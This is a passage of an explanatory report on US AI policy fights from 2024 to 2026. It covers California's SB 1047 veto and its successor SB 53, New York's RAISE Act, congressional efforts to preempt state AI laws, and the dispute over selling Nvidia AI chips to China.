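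A separate question was whether developers knew how to take those precautions. Lofgren and Eshoo said the standards and tests the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped, and concluded there was no evidence to justify such a restrictive law. Anthropic agreed that the science was young but thought the bill would push companies to improve it, because a court would consider the quality of their protocols. They disagreed about whether legal pressure would produce better tests or merely penalize companies for lacking them.

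Finally, many opponents wanted Washington to act instead. OpenAI said the federal government should regulate AI, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged that they had often defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal override, but thought AI affected the national interest too much for a state to lead. Anthropic agreed that federal rules might be best in theory, but doubted that Congress would pass any in time. Congress had passed no general law on frontier models by the time Newsom had to decide.

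### How the legislators voted

The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024, before most of the campaign against it. The Assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amendments 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

The Assembly split mostly along party lines, according to the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Democrats voted 46 to 7 in favor and Republicans 9 to 2 against. Nine Democrats and six Republicans did not vote. The Democrats who voted no included Evan Low, whose district covered part of Silicon Valley. Robert Rivas, the Assembly speaker to whom Lofgren and Eshoo had addressed their letter, voted yes.

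Political scientists had already found a similar divide in other states. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examined which states had adopted AI policies and how individual legislators had voted on AI bills, separating bills that protect consumers from bills that promote economic development. Democrats and liberal legislators were more likely to support the consumer protection bills. States also made less AI policy when unemployment and inflation were rising, which suggests that legislators worried about the economic cost of regulating.

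The study appeared before the votes on SB 1047, and a bill about catastrophic risk is not a typical consumer protection measure, but the study's results still describe the Assembly vote well. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, which used keywords to identify AI bills from 43 states in 2023 and 2024, likewise describes Republicans as favoring minimal regulation and Democrats as favoring active regulation with ethical safeguards. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) uses case studies and a survey to examine how AI policy, which at first seemed bipartisan, became partisan.

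Outside the legislature, party was a much poorer guide to positions on SB 1047. The best-known politicians who opposed the bill were Democrats, and its most famous supporter was campaigning for a Republican. This kind of split does not appear in roll-call studies because they cover only legislators.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that its strict standards would apply even to basic functions, regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

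Although Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. Lofgren, by contrast, praised the veto and repeated that the federal government should handle the issue, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

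Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill for doing both too little and too much, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The complaint has some merit, since a governor worried about small models would want a broader law, while one worried about burdens on basic functions would want a narrower one. But Newsom's doubts about regulating models by size gained support within four months, when DeepSeek released R1, built with roughly a thirtieth of SB 1047's computing threshold.

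### A narrower law in California, then in New York

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and other academics to help develop what he called workable guardrails. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener wrote these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

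New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Two Democrats, Assemblyman Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored it. Like SB 1047, the version that passed prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53.

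| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Close to SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Required ability to shut down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
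| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 30 percent of training computing cost | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Support shifted as the bills changed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed its successor, SB 53. Li opposed SB 1047, then helped lead the group whose advice shaped SB 53. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 a qualified assessment, endorsed SB 53 outright. Meta called SB 53 a positive step, and OpenAI welcomed its path toward consistency with federal rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also spoke well of the revised New York law, while asking for a national one. Andreessen Horowitz still opposed any state regulation of AI development.

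The new laws did not address Newsom's main reason for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 still identifies frontier models by the same threshold of training compute, and it adds a revenue test that leaves out smaller developers. It made bigger changes to what companies had to do. In 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo said they would support SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster, and they praised its public reporting requirements. SB 53 kept versions of all three and dropped most of what they had opposed.

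To win wider agreement, Wiener gave up the state's power to keep a dangerous model off the market. A developer must publish a safety plan and follow it, but the plan can be weak. Anthropic had warned Newsom in a 2024 letter that transparency alone might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" with little to fear except public disapproval. It had also recommended stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes. The laws make voluntary promises enforceable, though a $1 million penalty is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

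SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a federal law overrides it first, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own plan required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the plan required those safeguards only when a model could also act on its own for long periods, and that it had followed the law. The dispute was over the wording of OpenAI's plan because SB 53 sets no standard for when a model is too dangerous to release.

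## The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

While Wiener was working on SB 53 in the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to make laws like it unenforceable. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a moratorium on state AI laws the year before, according to the Associated Press. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, chair of the Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing where Sam Altman testified. Altman said it was very hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The same month, House Republicans wrote a ten-year moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax and spending cuts.

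### How the moratorium failed

The House text would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models or systems for ten years, with a few exceptions. The provision got little attention before the House passed the package by one vote on May 22. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican of the populist right, voted for the package and then said she had not known it contained the moratorium. She called the moratorium a violation of states' rights and said she would have voted no had she known, Transformer reported.

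Republicans chose the budget bill because reconciliation would let them pass it without Democratic votes. But the Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly about policy from such bills. A plain ban on state laws would probably have broken the rule, so Cruz turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal funds. In the version his committee published on June 5, states that regulated AI models could lose access to $500 million for AI infrastructure that the bill added to an existing broadband program. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explains that the Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules, accepted this once the committee specified that the condition did not apply to the program's original $42 billion.

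The broadband condition satisfied the parliamentarian, but it let opponents warn states that all $42 billion was at risk. Axios concluded that the link to broadband had backfired. By late June the opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the law firm Covington. Labor unions, religious organizations, and more than 100 consumer and children's groups also asked Congress to drop the measure. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and a former press secretary to Trump, organized the governors' letter. In it, the governors praised Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" and objected only to taking away states' power to protect their citizens.

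Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist, went on Steve Bannon's podcast and urged listeners to call their senators about what he called an "AI amnesty" for monopolists. Davis told the Associated Press that he also texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, while David Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Cruz were pressing the president to support the measure.

Over the last weekend of June, Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's loudest Republican opponent in the Senate. The moratorium would last five years instead of ten. States could keep enforcing generally applicable laws, including those on child safety and on the use of a person's name, image or voice, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Cruz said Trump had called the agreement terrific.

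Opponents attacked the exception as a loophole. A law requiring chatbots to protect children burdens chatbots more than other products, so a company could argue that the burden was disproportionate. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, warned that the wording would cause litigation without protecting the laws Blackburn cared about. But Neil Chilson of the free-market Abundance Institute thought the revised exception made those laws safer. Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office, and on Monday night, about a day after signaling her support, she abandoned the deal. She joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on July 1.

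### What the 99 votes meant

Cruz voted to strike his own proposal, as did every other Republican who had supported it, except possibly Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Tillis cast the only vote against the amendment and also opposed the larger budget bill. Jim Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said in a statement quoted by Brown and O'Brien that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive.

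A vote before the deal collapsed would have been much closer. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had opposed the moratorium, and Susan Collins had joined Blackburn in sponsoring the amendment. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus had voted with these five Republicans, the amendment would have passed 52 to 48. Cruz said his compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. On these numbers, she would also have needed to bring at least one of the other four Republicans with her, which was possible but far from certain.

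Once the measure was lost, its supporters had little reason to go on record against state laws protecting children. Republican leaders also needed to finish a budget bill, which passed later that day only with Vice President Vance's tie-breaking vote. The 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium agreed only on removing a provision that had already failed, and several of them were soon looking for another way to pass it. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, 2026) therefore overstates the opposition when it describes Congress as "essentially unanimous" in defeating the moratorium.

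### Different reasons for the same vote

Many Republican opponents were defending state authority in general and would have objected to a similar ban on another subject. Others wanted to protect a particular law. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass legislation on AI and children, and the Texas legislature would not hold another regular session for well over a year. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to Congress that the moratorium would license companies to sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability."

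Blackburn was concerned partly about Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Nashville's music industry supported and which stops companies from using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Unions wanted states to be able to regulate automated hiring and firing or limit the replacement of workers while Congress did nothing. Many on the populist right also wanted to punish large technology companies for what they saw as censorship during the pandemic.

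The AI safety camp worried that nobody could predict what the technology would do within the ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in The New York Times that June and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Greene wrote in a post quoted by the Associated Press that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in a decade, so tying the states' hands was "potentially dangerous." In her case the states' rights argument and the fear of advanced AI led to the same conclusion, but the two could also conflict. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe might welcome a strict federal law that overrode the states, which a defender of states' rights would oppose.

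Cruz tried to exploit these differences through his deal with Blackburn. It offered exemptions to the people who cared about children and musicians, but nothing to unions, the safety camp or defenders of state authority. It nearly worked because Cruz only had to satisfy a few Republican senators.

By the tests for a governing coalition, this was parallel opposition. The opponents endorsed and voted for the same amendment, but it only deleted existing text, and they had not agreed on an alternative. Paxton wanted Texas to keep its light regulation and favored limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who also sponsored the amendment, wanted much more regulation. Cantwell hoped the vote would allow Congress to write a national framework, but few of the conservatives who had called their senators were asking for one.

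### The case for one national rule

A developer sells the same AI model nationwide because it cannot practically train a separate version for each state. When states impose different duties on how companies build models, the developer has to satisfy all of them at once, so the strictest large state sets the rule for the country. Texans then live under a policy made by California legislators they cannot vote out, which is hard to defend as self-government. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce partly to prevent this kind of problem, and supporters of the moratorium argued that few products cross state lines as easily as AI.

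Complying with state laws is also harder for small companies, because a company with ten employees can't pay lawyers to track legislation in 50 states as Google can. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, told Axios that the Senate had left startups to deal with a "chaotic patchwork." By this argument, people who fear that a few companies will dominate AI should want one set of rules.

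Supporters added that time lost to conflicting state rules helped China. Lutnick said the provision would let American companies build technology for the military and critical industries without interference from politicians hostile to innovation. A state legislature has little reason to consider the country's position against China, because it answers to people who may be harmed by products sold in the state. Ryan Fournier, chairman of Students for Trump and an executive at an AI startup, wrote that the moratorium stopped California and New York "from handing our future to Communist China."

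Some of the evidence for a patchwork of state laws was weaker than it sounded. Thierer spoke of more than 1,000 AI-related laws "popping up across the nation," but most of these were bills, and most bills fail. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, noted that many industries already deal with different state and local rules. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the moratorium, said conservatives all wanted to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so."

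The interstate commerce argument is stronger for rules on building models than for rules on using them. If a landlord in Denver uses software to reject tenants, Colorado can regulate the landlord without affecting anyone in Texas. The moratorium covered both kinds of law. It also set no national rules to replace the state ones, so a company would have gone from many sets of AI rules to almost none. Its defenders could reply that ordinary law on fraud and negligence would still apply and that a pause would give Congress time to act. But Congress had passed little technology regulation in the previous decade, and a ten-year pause would have removed much of the pressure on it. Chilson, who had wanted the moratorium, agreed after the vote that Congress still "has a job to do" on a federal framework.

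Free-market advocates disagreed about preemption. Rand Paul, a libertarian-leaning Republican from Kentucky, opposed the moratorium as federal overreach that would stop states from experimenting, according to Reason. On this view, competition between states discourages bad regulation. A state that regulates badly loses businesses to its neighbors, and other states learn from its mistake, but businesses cannot escape a bad federal law by moving to another state. Any power that a Republican Congress takes from the states also stays in Washington when Democrats win. Thierer and Chilson believed that the effects of a state's experiment with AI regulation would spread beyond its borders, so a mistake would harm its neighbors too. Both sides wanted light regulation but disagreed about which level of government was more likely to provide it.

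### The defense bill and the executive order

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised after the vote to keep working on preemption. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again circulating language to block state enforcement by November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to attach it to the NDAA, and Trump called for a single federal standard. But the bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and many of the Republicans who had fought the moratorium in the summer objected again. In early December Scalise conceded that the NDAA was not the best place for the provision, and negotiators left it out.

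Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It required the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of their broadband money, a new form of Cruz's condition. Trump also asked his advisers to draft legislation for a national standard, but told them not to propose overriding state child safety laws, an issue over which the moratorium had lost a lot of support.

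An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Federal law overrides state law when Congress has legislated, or when an agency acts within powers Congress gave it. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order threatens states with lawsuits and the loss of money, so its effect depends on how judges and state legislators respond.

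The main test was in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI for important decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law based on notifying people, which Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed on May 14, 2026. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The administration got much of what it wanted without winning a case. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, because Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it and legislators had already delayed it.

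The Federal Trade Commission took a different approach in July 2026, voting 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission "does not have the authority to preempt state law." By the end of November, no court had ruled on either the task force's or the commission's position.

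Nathan Sanders and Schneier wrote in March that Trump's order had "neutered" the states' ability to regulate AI, which overstated its effect. Six months after he signed it, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois legislators passed a safety bill for the largest models in May. Sanders and Schneier's claim that the order damaged Trump's populist credentials is better supported, since he had sided with the industry against many of his own party's governors and activists.

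### Offering something in return

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard." On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a more serious offer to the states' defenders. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years and left laws on the use of AI alone, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

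The draft would have replaced California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois bill with federal rules. It would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, argued that the draft would make leading state laws national standards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, said it would turn the existing floor for state legislation into a ceiling. The two descriptions are compatible, because the draft would have given people in other states protections that Californians already had while taking away California's power to add to them.

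Opposition again came from several directions. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The leaders of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union called the draft a giveaway to the industry at workers' expense. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime." In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal safety framework so far but harmful overall because of its sweeping preemption.

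House Democrats split publicly over Trahan's draft. On the day she released it, a Democratic commission on AI led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer said it could not support a bill that "does not meet the enormity of the moment." Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the preemption clause. Lieu said the commission spoke only for itself and that he agreed with Trahan about the urgency, but he objected that she had not built a consensus. He promised a Democratic framework by the end of the year for the party to use if it won the House.

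Trahan was offering preemption in exchange for binding rules from a Republican Congress. If Democrats expected to control the next Congress, they could wait and perhaps get the rules with fewer concessions. Her best argument was that powerful models would arrive before the election. The commission could answer that a bad preemption clause might be hard to get rid of, even if it had an end date, because companies would lobby to extend it.

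Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep generally applicable laws, rules for companies that use AI and laws protecting minors, among others, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

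| Proposal | What states would give up | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Enforcing most AI laws for ten years | None |
| Senate version, June 2025 | The same, or access to a $500 million fund | None |
| Cruz and Blackburn's deal, June 2025 | The same for five years, with exemptions for child safety and artists | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Safety plans, audits, incident reports |
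| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk | Safety plans, audits, incident reports |

The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *ICYMI* quotes the group calling the new version "the best proposal (so far)." The group had objected to how much the draft preempted, not to preemption itself.

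Senator Blackburn's own bill, according to an outline from her office, would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, such as SB 53. When she sank the moratorium in July 2025, she helped the AI safety camp preserve the states' power to pass such laws, but she did it to protect children and musicians. A coalition for a national law could include her and Public Knowledge, but it would leave out some of the people who were on her side in 2025.

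### Preemption after the 2026 elections

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating a bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The negotiators had not published a text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan 2026) describes plans to require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and to let the government block some releases. The bill would also override state laws. Cruz had moved a long way from the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal rules. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn would have overridden some state laws too.

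Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the result not to end the patchwork of state laws but says it could bring a federal standard. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act based on "floor preemption," which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. This answers Carson's complaint about a ceiling, but it gives up much of what made preemption attractive to companies. In July the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte had promoted the bill as a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork. With a federal floor, California could still go further than other states, and judges might have to decide which of two safety laws is "more protective."

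Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto what they pass. As of early December 2026, no federal law preempted state AI regulation, and New York's RAISE Act was on course to take effect two days before the new Congress begins.

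## Selling AI chips to China

Almost everyone in the fight over state AI laws claimed to be helping the United States beat China. Politicians with that same aim support opposite policies on chip sales, and the sharpest conflict is between the Trump administration and Republican committee chairmen who support it on most other subjects.

Politicians argued much less about chip sales to China from 2022 to 2024. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, began requiring licenses to ship the most advanced AI chips to China, which it would refuse by default. The rules also covered machines for making such chips. Nvidia designed slower chips for China that fell just under the limits. BIS tightened the limits in 2023 to cover those chips, and Nvidia then produced another, the H20. Republicans mostly complained that Biden's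 controls had too many gaps.

Biden's last step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, was more divisive. It would have created a tiered licensing system for advanced chips worldwide. Industry and allied governments protested, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

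### From a ban to a 25 percent payment

At first Trump was stricter than Biden on China itself. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, and Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $5.5 billion. In July the administration let sales resume after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president. Then in December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's processing power, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. The same terms applied to a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.

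BIS wrote the new policy into a rule in January 2026, replacing its presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for these chips. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers screened their own users to keep the Chinese military from getting access. Shipments of each chip to China could not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. Khawam (2026) calculated in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that this cap would still let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year.

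The 25 percent payment takes the form of a tariff on chips ultimately bound for China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and critics question whether calling the charge a tariff makes it legal. Many hawks had a more basic objection, which was that the administration had relaxed security controls in exchange for money after earlier administrations had told Beijing the controls were not negotiable.

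### Sell the chips, or withhold them?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to do without them. Programmers write much of the world's AI software with CUDA, a set of tools that works only on Nvidia's chips, and moving that software to another company's chips takes time and money. As long as Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei lose the orders that would pay for better designs, and Washington can threaten to cut off the supply of American chips. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology while keeping the best chips at home.

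Huang cited Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market as evidence, saying in May 2025 that it had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. Chinese chipmakers gained customers under the controls, but Beijing had been subsidizing them since long before 2022, so it is hard to know how much of their growth the controls caused.

Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, thinks the policy gives away America's main advantage. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the lack of advanced chips was the "central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI." China's chipmakers are behind in design and cannot make enough chips even at their current quality. Selling up to the January cap would therefore roughly triple China's new supply for the year.

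Some of the best evidence for this view comes from China. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist said there was at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and named limited computing power as the main obstacle. Neither man was defending American policy, but Chinese developers who want Washington to sell more chips have a reason to stress the shortage.

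Opponents also doubted that the conditions on sales could work. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that a buyer can move chips once they are inside China, and that the most likely buyers have documented ties to the military. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, concluded from the rule that no policy could allow sales and still be enforceable and protect national security. He wanted to ban all AI chip exports to China.

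DeepSeek built its R1 model on one of the slower chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 export limits. Supporters of selling chips to China took this as proof that controls push Chinese engineers to make better use of limited hardware, while opponents took it as proof of what China achieves when Washington's controls still let useful chips through.

When Trump allowed sales of the H20, Chinese officials told companies not to buy it. After he approved the H200, they paused orders, then gave large companies conditional permission to buy it while reportedly requiring them to buy domestic chips too. This partly supports Sacks, because Beijing would have no reason to ration American chips if it saw no danger in them. But it also suggests that his plan won't work. If Beijing allows only enough imports to cover what its own factories can't supply, those imports won't take customers from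 Huawei. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor trade association, said the purpose of importing was "to catch up better."

The choice also depends on how soon someone expects AI to transform military power. Those who expect it within a few years will want to keep computing power from China now, even if that strengthens Huawei later, while those who expect a contest lasting decades will worry more about Huawei.

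### Chipmakers against their customers

Nvidia and AMD lose sales when Washington closes the Chinese market. Developers such as Anthropic compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips, so controls help them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the exports to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He gives national security as his reason and the AI safety camp has often agreed with him, but the policy he favors would also hold back his competitors. (In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's own models.)

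Cloud companies have more mixed interests. They buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips and compete for a limited supply, so they gain if American customers get chips first. They also build data centers abroad, where license requirements slow them down. A bill can win their support by giving them priority at home or easier rules overseas, and each of the two main bills in Congress offered one of these.

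### The GAIN AI Act

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican close to Trump, and Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat from Massachusetts, backed the GAIN AI Act in 2025. The bill would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. This turned a dispute about China into one about who should get chips first, which gave companies and startups that were waiting for chips a reason to support the bill. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft supported it.

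Nvidia replied that sales to China did not deprive any American customer of chips and that the bill would restrict competition worldwide to solve a problem that did not exist. If so, the requirement would have meant little more than extra paperwork for Nvidia. But demand for its best chips exceeded supply, so having to supply American buyers first could have delayed sales to China indefinitely.

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of its version of the defense bill. Senators voted on the whole bill, so the vote is weak evidence of how many wanted the chip rule. The House version had no such rule, and the White House and Nvidia lobbied negotiators to leave it out of the final text. In December, the negotiators left out both the chip rule and the preemption of state AI laws. Within days, Trump announced the H200 sales. Neither the hawks nor the tech right got their measure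 into the bill, but Trump gave the tech right much of what it wanted on chip sales and state AI laws through executive action.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote the next bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act. It would have the government treat advanced chips somewhat like weapons. The version his committee considered in January 2026 sorts the chips into two tiers.

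"Covered" chips include the H200. Before Commerce could license their export to China, Russia, Iran or another country of concern, it would have to give two congressional committees 30 days' notice. Congress could block the sale during that time by passing a joint resolution. "Restricted" chips are more powerful, such as the best of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and Commerce would have to refuse every application to export them to those countries. It would also have to refuse applications for any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that was powerful enough to count as covered. Nvidia therefore could not repeat what it did with the H20 by designing a new chip to fit just under the upper limit.

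The bill would also cancel existing licenses for covered chips and freeze new ones until two weeks after the administration gave Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. It would exempt cloud companies from some licensing requirements when they put chips in their own data centers in friendlier countries.

Mast copied the review from the Arms Export Control Act, which has let Congress object to large weapons sales since the 1970s. That law's history suggests that Congress would rarely block a chip sale by resolution. According to Khawam, members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales, and none has stopped a sale, because the president can veto a resolution and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Congress has more influence earlier in the process, when the State Department tells committee leaders about a sale in confidence and usually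 waits if one of them objects. It is uncertain whether Commerce would do the same for chips, because the practice is a custom that the bill could not create.

A few days before the committee met, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill within a two-day span. They included Laura Loomer, Brad Parscale and Ryan Fournier, who had defended the moratorium on state laws as protection against Communist China. Their posts shared phrases, and two contained the same typing error. Several claimed the bill would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, "greenlight" chip sales to China. But the bill gave no member of Congress the power to approve a sale, and blocking one would have taken a vote of both chambers.

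The publication Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns before, but it did not establish who had organized or paid for this one. Mast blamed Huang and his "paid minions," but Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. Sacks shared a post saying that the bill would tie Trump's hands, and added, "Correct." That objection did not depend on who paid for the campaign, because a president bargaining with Beijing has less to offer if Congress can cancel part of the deal.

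The campaign may even have backfired. On January 21 the committee approved the bill 42 to 2. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* identifies the two opponents as Republicans Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia. Neither explained his vote at the meeting. The one member who voted present, California Republican Darrell Issa, objected on free-market grounds that the bill would turn Congress into a regulator and could delay production. He wanted the review at the start of the licensing process instead of the end.

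Democrats accepted less than they wanted. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, had introduced his own bill to ban H200 sales outright, but he praised Mast's version because it would delay those sales and stop Blackwell sales for at least two years. Outside Congress, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, and American Compass, which promotes economic nationalism on the right, supported Mast's bill.

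The same members then split along party lines over a nonbinding statement. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed an amendment declaring that selling H200s to China endangered national security, and the committee rejected it. Mast said the amendment would disregard the bill's security conditions on sales, although he had publicly told Sacks "I advise the opposite" about selling H200s to China. Republicans were willing to limit Trump's power to carry out his policy, but not to state on the record that it was dangerous.

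This was a governing coalition, at least on the committee, but it could survive only if its Democratic members didn't insist on blaming the president.

### Huang's resignation and the inquiries

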